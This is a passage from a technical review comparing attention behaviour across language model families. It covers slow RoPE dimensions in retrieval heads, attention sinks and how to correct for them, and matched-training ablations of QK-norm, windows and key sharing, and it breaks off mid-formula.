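Zeroing 32 slow dimensions reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18. In further controls at 16 dimensions, Bayram found that recall stayed at 1.00 after zeroing the fastest dimensions, the largest dimensions, or the slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 2.17 to 2.19. Zeroing 16 slow dimensions had a larger effect in Qwen2.5, where recall fell to 0.31, but perplexity also rose by about 10 percent, so the damage was less specific to retrieval.

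Bayram's explanation is that the slow dimensions encode long-range position, but they hold almost no information about distance in these prompts. The passphrase was about 2,000 tokens from the question. Over that distance, RoPE rotates the 16 slowest pairs in OLMo 2 (the 32 slowest dimensions) by at most 0.11 radians, so their cosines stay above 0.99. The heads seem more likely to use these dimensions to match content, as Barbero and colleagues suggest for slow pairs in general.

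Oka and colleagues provide some support for this. They stopped rotating the slowest quarter of pairs instead of zeroing them, which removes only the position and keeps the content. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, perplexity on texts of 4,096 tokens did not change, but in Phi-3 perplexity rose from 2.8 to 46 when only the slowest tenth stopped rotating. Perplexity is a poor measure of retrieval, but applying the same change to Bayram's retrieval heads and measuring recall would test the two explanations directly.

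### Two detectors, different heads

Bayram's study also shows how much a comparison can depend on how researchers find the heads. A second detector measured attention from the correct answer's tokens back to the passphrase. Only 22 percent of the heads found by either detector in Qwen2.5 were found by both, compared with 47 percent in OLMo 2. The signs for dimension size were opposite with both detectors, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

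The size of the zeroing effect depends on which detector is used to find the heads. In Mistral 7B, Bayram zeroed the slowest dimensions in half of the detected heads. Recall fell by about 0.2 with the first detector's heads and by 1.0 with the second's. The number of heads matters too. Recall fell by 0.005 when Bayram zeroed these dimensions in 31 percent of the first detector's heads, and by 0.69 when Bayram zeroed them in all of those heads. Someone who always zeroed them in the 30 strongest heads could have concluded that Mistral retrieves facts by a different mechanism, when the test had left most of its retrieval heads unchanged.

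Bayram therefore declines to compare effect sizes across models and claims only that the effect has the same direction in all five models tested (OLMo 2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral). This is the right conclusion, because most of the results beyond OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 7B come from a single seed, and the second detector's zeroing tests cover only two models.

### RoPE and NoPE heads side by side

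Comparing RoPE and NoPE heads inside one model avoids differences in training data and tokenizer. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models with 376 million and 776 million parameters in which each layer contains both kinds of heads. They measured each head's entropy and divided it by the maximum for the text length, so it runs from 0 to 1. At 4,096 tokens, a value of 0.5 is 4.16 nats. They also measured a hit rate, which is how often a hidden fact's location is among the tokens a head weights most.

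NoPE heads tended to spread their weight more widely (higher entropy) and to include the right place more often (higher hit rate). RoPE heads were more selective and more often attended to nearby tokens and the start of the text. The same pattern appeared when all the heads in a layer were of the same kind. A model family with many NoPE heads could therefore have a higher average entropy than a pure RoPE family because of this design choice alone.

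When Liu and colleagues added random noise to one kind of head at a time, noise in the RoPE heads lowered performance on long-text tasks more, even though the hit rates might suggest that retrieval depends mostly on the NoPE heads. They suggest that NoPE heads find roughly the right region and RoPE heads filter out irrelevant text. The noise test doesn't show what either kind of head contributes, but models with three RoPE heads for every NoPE head usually performed best, which fits this explanation.

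The mix also changed how the heads of each kind behaved. As the share of NoPE heads rose from a quarter to three quarters, the entropy and hit rates of the remaining RoPE heads fell. Their attention formula was the same in every mix, so even a comparison limited to RoPE heads can show differences that come from the other heads in the model.

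## How much of the difference between maps comes from attention to the first token?

Position encoding affects which words a head attends to, but in most language models much of the attention weight goes to an attention sink, usually the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives exceptionally high attention but carries little information. Two maps can look alike mainly because both have most of their weight in the first column, or different because only one does.

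### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Suppose a head copies names from earlier in the text, but the text contains none. Because each row of its map adds up to 1, the head can't give every token a weight of zero. If it spreads its weight evenly, it writes the average of all the value vectors into the current position, which could disturb later layers. But if one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can put its weight there and write almost nothing.

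Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, work out how much weight this takes. Suppose the sink's value has a length of at most c₀, and all other values extend at least c₁ in some shared direction. If the sink gets weight p, the head's output extends at least (1 − p)c₁ − p c₀ in that direction. To keep the output no longer than δ, the head therefore needs

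p ≥ (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₁ = 1, c₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the sink has to get at least 86 percent of the weight. The bound depends on the other values sharing a direction. If they pointed in many directions, they could cancel out, and a head could write nothing by spreading its weight across them.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vector is also short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which is enough to give the token the highest attention logits.

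They then tested the explanation on small models with about 60 million parameters. They measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads that give a token more than 0.3 of their attention weight on average in a text of 64 tokens. When they gave each head an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero, 73 percent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and none used the first token. When they replaced the zero vector with a fixed vector of large norm, only 1.5 percent of heads used the extra key, and 26 percent used the first token. Validation loss hardly changed. This is good causal evidence that a key becomes a sink because attending to it adds little to the head's output.

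Attention to the first token also depends partly on the requirement that weights add up to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made a small model's sigmoid weights add up to 1, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads.

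### Why the first token

The first token doesn't have to be meaningful to serve as a sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which made the phenomenon widely known, compared two models with 160 million parameters, one of which was trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. In that model, attention concentrated on the dedicated token across layers and heads. To generate long texts with limited memory, it had to keep only that token from the start of the text, while the ordinary model had to keep several.

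Gu and colleagues found that sinks form early in training, between 1,000 and 2,000 steps in their default setup, but not if there is too little training data. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15 to 41 percent, with no change in architecture. When the researchers put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that position.

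Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar to tell apart. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they slow this mixing, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should need more of them. The researchers trained models with 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight was 46 percent at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

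Their most direct test is less convincing. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B and found that the change spread further through the model when they left out the start token, which normally acts as the sink. But Gemma models are meant to be run with a start token. In their own small models, removing a start token that was always present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the change could have spread further in Gemma because the model no longer worked properly.

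The model may use RoPE to identify the first token, since Barbero's earlier work on Gemma 7B linked one head's attention to the first token with a band of slowly rotating pairs. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, using texts without a start token. They rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The table shows sink rates in percent.

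| Model | First token, with start token | First token, without start token | Same, with first key rotated differently | Token 16, before and after forcing it to attend only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 93 | 93 | 1 → 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99 | 92 | 91 | 0 → 74 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 98 | 3 | 15 | 4 → 15 |
| Qwen2 7B | not tested | 82 | 79 | 0 → 51 |
| Pythia 1B | not tested | 73 | 75 | 0 → 47 |

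The different rotation barely lowered the sink rate in any model. But the texts had only 64 tokens, and with Llama 3's base of 500,000, about half of the pairs turn by less than 0.1 radians over that distance, so the test left the slow pairs almost unchanged. Heads could still use them to attend to the sink. Gu and colleagues found stronger evidence that sinks don't require RoPE. Their small models had a sink rate of 18 percent with RoPE and 20 percent with no position encoding.

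Kiya and colleagues propose that the causal mask distinguishes the first token from later ones. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head outputs that token's own value unmixed, while later tokens get mixtures. When they forced token 16 to attend only to itself, it became an attention sink too, as the last column shows. Doing this in only the first three layers produced at least 90 percent of the effect. The effect was weak in Mistral, and they don't know why.

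These accounts are compatible, since one explains how a model can recognize the first token and the others explain why attending to it helps. The details probably differ between families. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a particular circuit and notes that other models have sinks but lack one or another of the circuit's components. The presence of sinks in two models is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism, even the one that produces the sink.

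### Start tokens

The table also shows that omitting the start token can easily create a false difference between families. On plain text, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B have sink rates of 92 and 3 percent without a start token, but 99 and 98 percent with one.

Training affects how much a model depends on its start token. Barbero and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models with 120 million parameters. One always had the start token in first position during training, and its sink rate fell from 91 percent to almost zero when they removed the token. The other saw such a token only as a boundary between documents, and its sink rate was 65 percent with or without it. Researchers should use the format that each model saw in training, even if the prompts then differ by a token.

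### Learned sinks and gates

Some developers give heads another way to do nothing. In gpt-oss, the learned term in the softmax denominator is exp z, where each head has its own z:

A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i) + exp z]

The extra term takes weight but has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. In the example row with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a z of 3 takes 0.64 of the weight and leaves 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 for the tokens. The proportions between the tokens don't change, so the cosine similarity with the original row is 1. But the usual entropy formula gives 0.66 nats instead of 0.83, only because the three remaining weights no longer add up to 1. A researcher has to rescale these weights to add up to 1 before comparing their entropy with that of another family.

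Learned sinks don't always replace the first token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that a learned sink reduced attention to the first token in a 1-billion-parameter model, but the token still received a substantial share. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a gpt-oss-style sink and found that some heads used it while others kept using the first token. The final design omits the sink, partly for this reason.

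Gated attention, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When these numbers are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the most effective version, which gates each entry of a head's output separately, reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

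Even a gated model can have sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* counts a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average. In Qwen3.6-27B, which also has gates, 45 of 50 prompts produced such a layer at a length of 64 tokens, and 27 did at 256 tokens. The number also varied by layer. At 256 tokens, 11 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. Llama already has strong sinks in the first layer measured. If we matched these two models by relative depth, we would find large or small differences depending on the layer.

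Changes outside the attention heads can affect sinks too. Luo and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 1B with attention residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers through a second softmax, and the model's sink on the start token became stronger. In otherwise identical models, changing QK-norm or window size also changed how much weight sinks received.

### Sink rates across designs

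*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports tests of four designs with about 1 million parameters each, on inputs of 96 to 768 tokens. The researchers trained these models themselves and did not measure any released model. They plan to run the million-token tests in later work.

They report the average attention mass on the first token over all softmax heads. At 96 tokens, it was 0.316 with the standard softmax, 0.261 with gates, and 0.183 and 0.202 in two hybrids that mostly use linear attention, which has no softmax. These differences are hard to interpret because the three runs of the standard design, which differed only in their seed, gave 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. The hybrids also never learned the retrieval task. The researchers call the result for gates inconclusive and note that their gates stayed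 mostly open, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in a much larger gated model trained for far longer.

Their clearest result came from training the standard design to predict only the final answer instead of every token. The attention mass on the first token fell from 0.316 to 0.049, with nearly the same result across the three seeds. This fits the idea that attention sinks form because heads have to produce an output at many positions where they have nothing to add.

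Sequence length also complicates comparisons of sink mass. In the standard design, sink mass fell to 0.126 at 768 tokens, but it rose from about 30 to 97 times what the first token would get if attention were spread evenly (1/768 at that length).

For released models, the figures come from several studies and are not directly comparable:

| Model | Threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77% |
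| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, without the first layer | 0.3 | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B, without the first 16 layers | 0.3 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |

The Qwen3 figures are from *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), the last row is from Barbero and colleagues, and the rest are from Gu and colleagues. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same architecture, so most of the gap between 99 and 46 percent probably comes from the threshold. The Qwen3 rate rises from 70.4 to 84.7 percent when the average leaves out more of the early layers, where the sink hasn't formed.

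### What a sink does to a similarity score

Suppose two heads give the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) to three tokens, the first of which is a sink. Apart from the sink, the heads attend to different tokens, yet the cosine similarity between their weights is 0.94.

Attention to the first token can also make similar heads look different. Suppose one head gives weights of (0.8, 0.2) to a sink and a content token, and another gives (0, 1). Both attend to the same content token, but their cosine similarity is only 0.24. This could easily happen when the first head comes from Llama and the second from a model with gated attention.

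Longer texts make the first error worse. The table shows the similarity of two heads that attend to the same sink but to no other token in common.

| Weight on the sink | Rest on one token | Rest spread evenly over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

Cosine similarity squares the weights, so one weight of 0.2 counts for more than a hundred weights of 0.008. If heads attend broadly, even a modest sink can account for almost all of the measured similarity. This is why the SmallKV comparison left out the first few tokens.

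Entropy has a similar problem. If a head gives the sink a weight of a, the entropy of the row is

H(row) = H(a, 1 − a) + (1 − a) × H(rest)

where H(rest) is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to add up to 1. With a = 0.9, the way a head spreads its attention over the actual text counts for only a tenth of its usual amount.

The simplest way to measure how much of a difference between two families comes from the sink is to compare them with and without it.

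### Removing the sink

To remove the sink, a researcher deletes its column and divides each remaining weight by the new row sum. In the first example, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity falls from 0.94 to 0. In the second example, each row has a single weight of 1, and the similarity rises from 0.24 to 1.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what this leaves out. If the sink gets weight a and has a value of zero, the weighted sum of values in a head is exactly

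(1 − a) × [Ã(i, 2) v(2) + … + Ã(i, i) v(i)]

where Ã is the rescaled map. The rescaled map determines what the head writes, and the factor 1 − a determines how strongly. That factor does the same job as the gate in gated attention, and removing the sink discards it.

Removing the first token's column works only if that token's value is negligible. When Fu and colleagues set the value to zero in every head of Qwen3-8B, the average over nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1 and the MMLU score fell from 75.4 to 50.3, although they call the loss in performance negligible. When they did this only in heads that give the first token more than 0.75 of their weight, the average stayed at 70.4. In Qwen3-14B, the loss from changing every head was only about one point. The first token's value evidently matters in some heads, so it is safer to remove its column only in heads that give it most of their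 weight.

The first token may also not be the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks that form at layer 16 of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but found none in Llama 3.1 8B on the same mathematical texts. Removing only the first column would therefore leave more sink attention in Qwen's maps than in Llama's. Models with learned sinks may need this correction too, since Fu and colleagues note that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has one. They suggest identifying sinks as tokens with high attention weight and a short value vector. High weight alone isn't enough, because punctuation marks can attract a lot of attention and also hold a summary of the preceding text.

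### Weighting by value size

Researchers can multiply each weight by the length of O v(j), as Maiorca and colleagues do, instead of choosing which tokens to remove. Suppose this length is 0.05 for the sink and 1 for the other tokens. The rows of the first example become (0.04, 0.2, 0) and (0.04, 0, 0.2), with a similarity of 0.04. The rows of the second become (0.04, 0.2) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.98. These similarities are close to those obtained by removal, and the method also works for secondary sinks and for heads in which the first token's value matters.

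Cosine similarity still ignores how much each head writes in total. In the second example, both repairs make the heads look almost identical, although the second head writes about five times as much.

The amount of attention a head gives the first token can be the most informative thing about it. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the start token except after an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues found that, in this head, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small elsewhere. If a researcher removes the start token and rescales every row, the rows in which the head was idle look as prominent as those in which it was active. In a row with 0.99 on the start token, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 100, though they may be little more than noise.

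It is therefore better to report both the similarity of the rescaled rows and the amount of attention that didn't go to a sink. The second can also be used to weight the rows when averaging, so that idle rows count for little. In gpt-oss, attention to the learned sink has to count as sink attention too. In gated models, the gate measures activity more directly.

Fu and colleagues measured activity in roughly this way in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. In all three, a small set of heads was highly active and many others did little, even though attention to the first token differs greatly between the models' maps. The measurement compares head activity, which a plain map records in Llama but can miss entirely in the other two. It doesn't show that the active heads perform the same function in each model.

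## What happens when models are trained identically except for one attention choice?

Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next learned from different text, so comparing their attention maps can't show how much of the difference between their sinks comes from design. Researchers can avoid this problem with a matched-training ablation, in which they train two models on the same data with the same recipe and change one design choice. If the two models' maps differ by more than a change of random seed would explain, the design choice caused the difference.

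Earlier sections described several small experiments that varied only one attention choice. Two studies, one from the AI company Cohere and the other from the Allen Institute for AI, did the same with models of about 8 billion parameters and also examined where the models attend. Their results agree on most effects of QK-norm but conflict on attention entropy.

### What the match leaves out

Two designs can't always start from the same initial weights. RoPE adds no weights, so a RoPE model and a NoPE model can start as exact copies. A GQA model can't start as a copy of an MHA model, because its key and value matrices have a different shape.

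Key sharing also changes the number of parameters. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, going from 32 sets of keys and values per layer to 8 removes about 0.8 billion parameters. A researcher can accept the smaller model or put the parameters back by widening the feed-forward steps, but either way the models differ in more than key sharing.

The learning rate is a subtler problem because each design has its own best value. *SimpleGPT* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with and without QK-norm. QK-norm helped only slightly at a learning rate of 0.0002 and helped more at 0.002. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attention variants of equal size differ in how sensitive they are to the learning rate, so it searched for the best rate for each one.

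QK-norm makes this worse because it widens the range of learning rates that work. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, it helped keep training stable across three orders of magnitude of learning rate. A shared rate can therefore easily suit a model with QK-norm but be too high for one without it. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), removing QK-norm at the tuned learning rate made training diverge. That study also found that models with and without feed-forward steps trained best with different optimizers at 5 billion tokens, but this difference was gone by 30 billion. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the setup. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) also found a wider range of good rates with QK-norm, but a higher validation loss.

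Tuning every design separately would be fairer, but at 8 billion parameters it takes too much compute. Both large studies used one learning rate for every design.

### Three models from Cohere

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, trained three models with 8 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens each. One used RoPE, one RoPE with QK-norm, and one NoPE without QK-norm. All three had 32 layers of 32 heads, with four query heads sharing each set of keys. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of texts of up to 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, and raised the base from 10,000 to 2 million for the two RoPE models.

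The needle score in the table measures how well a model finds a sentence hidden in a document of 65,536 tokens, and 10 is perfect. The other tests use short texts, and their scores are percentages.

| | RoPE | RoPE with QK-norm | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| MMLU | 48.55 | 48.21 | 47.61 |
| HellaSwag | 73.74 | 73.68 | 72.16 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.30 | 68.23 | 66.42 |
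| ARC, easy | 81.05 | 80.54 | 76.94 |
| ARC, challenge | 39.13 | 38.98 | 37.12 |
| Needle score | 9.82 | 7.93 | 9.03 |

QK-norm changed scores on short texts by at most about half a point, but it lowered the needle test score by nearly two points out of ten. NoPE scored lower than RoPE on every test, but higher than QK-norm on the needle test. Each design had only one training run, so the smaller gaps could come from the seed.

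To see where the models attend, Yang and colleagues put the needle halfway through a text and divided the text into four parts: the first 10 tokens, the needle, the question and answer at the end, and everything else. They measured the attention mass from the question and answer to each part, averaged over all heads and layers.

The attention mass on the needle was highest with NoPE, lower with RoPE and lowest with QK-norm. QK-norm also put much less mass on the first 10 tokens and much more on the irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of vector length, which they think brings the logits closer together.

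However, needle mass didn't predict the needle score. In the Cohere models, NoPE gave the needle more mass than RoPE did but found it less reliably. *RePo* (2025), which lets a model assign its own positions to tokens, reports more needle mass than RoPE or NoPE and uses this to explain its better results on noisy text. But the Cohere models show that more mass can come with worse retrieval.

### Hybrids that split the work

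Yang and colleagues also trained a hybrid that alternates NoPE and RoPE layers. They pretrained it with a base of 10,000, then fine-tuned separate copies with different bases. The table shows attention mass at 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Layers | First 10 tokens | Needle | Other text | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE only, base 2 million | RoPE | 0.35 | 0.0201 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
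| Hybrid, base 10,000 | NoPE | 0.33 | 0.0765 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| | RoPE | under 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Hybrid, base 2 million | NoPE | 0.33 | 0.0712 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| | RoPE | 0.11 | 0.0046 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid, base 4 million | NoPE | 0.35 | 0.0369 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| | RoPE | 0.10 | 0.0039 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

In the hybrid with a base of 10,000, the NoPE layers gave the needle almost 200 times as much attention mass as the RoPE layers did. The RoPE layers attended more to the question and answer, and hardly at all to the first tokens. Yang and colleagues call this a division of labour, though the training objective did not require one.

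The base of 10,000 exaggerates the split, though. The pure RoPE model has a base of 2 million, so the hybrid with the same base is the better comparison. In that hybrid, the NoPE layers still gave the needle about 15 times as much attention mass as the RoPE layers did. A base of 10,000 probably makes retrieval hard for the RoPE layers in any case, because the needle is about 16,000 tokens from the question. Over that distance, even the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 1.8 radians, enough to make the cosine of an aligned match negative. With a base of 2 million, it turns by 0.01 radians.

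Averaging over all layers would hide the split between kinds of layer. In the hybrid with a base of 10,000, the average attention mass is 0.17 on the first tokens and 0.038 on the needle, but neither figure describes any kind of layer in that model. On average, the hybrid puts half as much attention on the first tokens as the pure RoPE model does, and twice as much on the needle.

The last two hybrids also show that a setting in one layer can change the maps of another. NoPE layers have no base, yet fine-tuning with a base of 4 million instead of 2 million halved their needle mass. The needle score at 128,000 tokens fell steadily as the base increased, from 8.04 at 10,000 to 7.46, 7.02 and then 6.20 at 4 million. The pure RoPE model scored 7.40. Yang and colleagues think that a larger base lets the RoPE layers reach further back and bring in noise, which then disturbs the NoPE layers.

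Fine-tuning the hybrid with a window of 8,192 tokens in its RoPE layers raised its score at 128,000 tokens from 8.04 to 9.56. The RoPE layers could no longer attend to the needle, so the NoPE layers must have been retrieving it. This is the closest either of the large studies comes to a causal test, although the model could adapt to the window during fine-tuning. Despite the higher score, the NoPE layers' attention mass on the needle at 128,000 tokens rose only from 0.044 to 0.047.

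Cohere then ran a larger experiment with 5 trillion training tokens, using three windowed RoPE layers for each global NoPE layer. On RULER's retrieval tasks at 256,000 tokens, this design scored 74.8, compared with 57.1 for an ordinary RoPE model. The two models differ in both windows and position encoding, so the result is evidence for the combination but not for either change alone.

### Twenty-six models from the Allen Institute

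Bertsch and colleagues trained their 26 models, called OlmPool, to find out why some families extend to long texts more easily than others. The models have between 7.0 and 8.1 billion parameters. Each trained on 140 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, with a larger RoPE base. The data, their order, the tokenizer and the learning rate schedule were the same for all. (One small exception is that the optimizer skips a step when the gradient is abnormally large, so a few batches of data count for some models and not for others.)

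The designs differ in normalization, key sharing, attention windows and the length of text used in pretraining. Every option comes from Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 or OLMo 3. Where key sharing removed parameters, the researchers widened the feed-forward layers.

The paper gives several reasons for using a single learning rate. The models cover only the first 140 billion tokens of a schedule meant for 5 trillion, so the rate had little time to change, and a test run with a 7-trillion-token schedule produced nearly the same result. All but one of the models also have the same depth. These reasons don't show that the rate suits every design equally. But the rate comes from OLMo 3, which has QK-norm, so any bias would more likely help than hurt the models with QK-norm, and those models did worse.

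The main measure is HELMET, a set of long-text tasks that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples in the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The Llama 3 design scored 52.4, the OLMo 3 design 47.5 and the Qwen3 design 46.9. The best model was a version of the Llama design with 16 sets of keys per layer instead of 8. (The paper also reports RULER scores, but two quite different models have identical rows there, so at least one row is probably an error.)

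Tests on short texts were poor predictors of these differences. The average of 16 standard benchmarks explained 17 percent of the variation in HELMET scores, and the final pretraining loss explained 29 percent. Two models can therefore score equally well on the usual benchmarks but differ greatly in how they handle distant text, as Cohere also found for QK-norm.

More training didn't remove the gaps. The worst design still scored lower after extension on 50 billion tokens than the Llama design did after 1 billion. When two designs were pretrained for much longer, the gap between them stayed roughly constant from 140 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

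### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

OlmPool contains several pairs of models that differ in one choice and share as many initial weights as their shapes allow. The table shows HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens for some of these pairs.

| Change | Rest of the design | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add QK-norm | Llama 3 | 52.4 | 51.4 |
| Add QK-norm | MHA with windows | 53.7 | 46.3 |
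| Add windows | MHA with QK-norm | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Add windows | Llama 3 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Go from 8 to 4 sets of keys | Llama 3 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Pretrain on texts of 4,096 tokens, not 8,192 | Llama 3 | 52.4 | 50.2 |

Some of the variation in these scores is due to chance. Bertsch and colleagues trained four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights, and the scores within each pair were 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points apart. Half of the differences in the table are smaller than 3 points. The models compared in the table share initial weights, which may make those comparisons more precise than the four pairs suggest, but the study doesn't test by how much.

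The clearest result comes from adding windows. In a model with separate keys for every head, they lowered the score by 1.1 points before rounding, which is well within the noise. In models with GQA, they lowered it by 9 points on average, and by 7.6 in the pair shown here. Neither windows nor GQA does much harm alone, so a researcher who tested them separately would have concluded that both are safe. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that each choice limits what attention can express, and that the limits add up. The number of harmful choices a model has, out of four, explains 67 percent of the variation in scores.

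The effect of QK-norm also depends on the rest of the architecture. It lowered the score by 7.4 points in the model with windows but by only 1.0 in the Llama design. Bertsch and colleagues report a drop of 3.8 points for Llama, but that comparison also moves the layer's main normalization from before each step to after it. Most of that drop came from the move, although the paper attributes the vast majority of such differences to QK-norm. The difference between 1.0 and 3.8 isn't much larger than the noise, so it is weak evidence for any theory.

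Some comparisons can't be made. Training with the normalization after each step but without QK-norm always diverged, so QK-norm can't be removed from the OLMo 3 design without changing something else. The worst model, which scored 29.9, has GQA, windows and per-head QK-norm, but it also trained at lower numerical precision and from initial weights that no other model uses. Comparing it with another model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of one attention choice.

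Because of these interactions, the effect of a choice such as QK-norm measured in one design doesn't carry over to another. Comparisons of released families therefore can't be corrected by simply subtracting that effect.

### Sinks, needles and retrieval heads

Bertsch and colleagues then measured attention in all 26 models on 100 long documents, including books, government reports and legal texts. They counted the first 100 tokens as the sink. Models with QK-norm had weaker sinks, as in the Cohere study. Among models without QK-norm, those with windows also had weaker sinks in their global layers. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that windows influence what global layers learn.

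Models with stronger sinks tended to have better HELMET scores, and sink strength explained 38 percent of the variation in scores. But the models with QK-norm form one cluster, with weak sinks and low scores, and the models without it form another, so QK-norm could produce much of the correlation by affecting both. The correlation therefore doesn't show that sinks are useful in themselves.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a smaller ablation in which raising head width from 8 to 128 steadily increased the share of attention sinks. When the researchers held the total width of a layer's heads constant, fewer, wider heads gave stronger sinks and better predictions. They think this is because a wider head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. Model families also differ in head width, so it is another possible cause when their sinks differ.

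For the needle test, Bertsch and colleagues first measured attention at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Every model with QK-norm gave the needle less attention than the models without QK-norm, which again agrees with Cohere. Needle attention was again a poor guide to performance, correlating with it at most slightly across the 26 models.

The researchers also looked for retrieval heads by measuring how much each head attended to the needle while the model was correctly repeating it. Scores were very low in all the models and differed little between designs. The researchers suggest that the models, which had seen only 150 billion tokens, may be too weak for the method to find such heads, or that something else may handle distant information this early in training. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that all 26 designs retrieve in the same way.

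### Why the two studies disagree about entropy

Yang and colleagues at Cohere report that QK-norm raises attention entropy, and they think that high entropy makes retrieval difficult. But Bertsch and colleagues report in OlmPool that QK-norm lowers attention entropy, and they list high entropy as a good sign for long texts.

Bertsch and colleagues haven't always been clear about whether QK-norm raises or lowers entropy. In an April 2026 version of their paper, the section whose heading states that QK-norm dampens entropy cites Cohere's finding of higher entropy and adds, "We also observe this effect". The August version keeps the claim that QK-norm reduces entropy but drops the quoted sentence.

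Neither study states its units. For Cohere, one can work them out from the highest entropy that each text length allows.

| Tokens | RoPE | QK-norm | Maximum in nats | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.02 | 10.71 | 8.99 | 12.97 |
| 32,000 | 6.95 | 12.46 | 10.37 | 14.97 |
| 128,000 | 7.62 | 14.14 | 11.76 | 16.97 |

The values for QK-norm are impossible in nats, so they are probably in bits. OlmPool's plots show values of roughly 5 to 8 for global layers at 32,000 tokens, which could be in either unit. The project's code page, Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), still listed the analysis scripts as forthcoming in May 2026, so the code couldn't confirm which unit was used. The choice of unit doesn't change the direction of a difference within one study, but the uncertainty about units makes it pointless to compare the two sets of numbers directly.

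A more likely source of the disagreement is what each study averaged. Bertsch and colleagues computed the entropy of each head separately. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as the entropy of an aggregated distribution, which suggests that they averaged attention over heads first. For N heads with weights A₁ to A_N over the same tokens, and Ā as their average, the two quantities are related by

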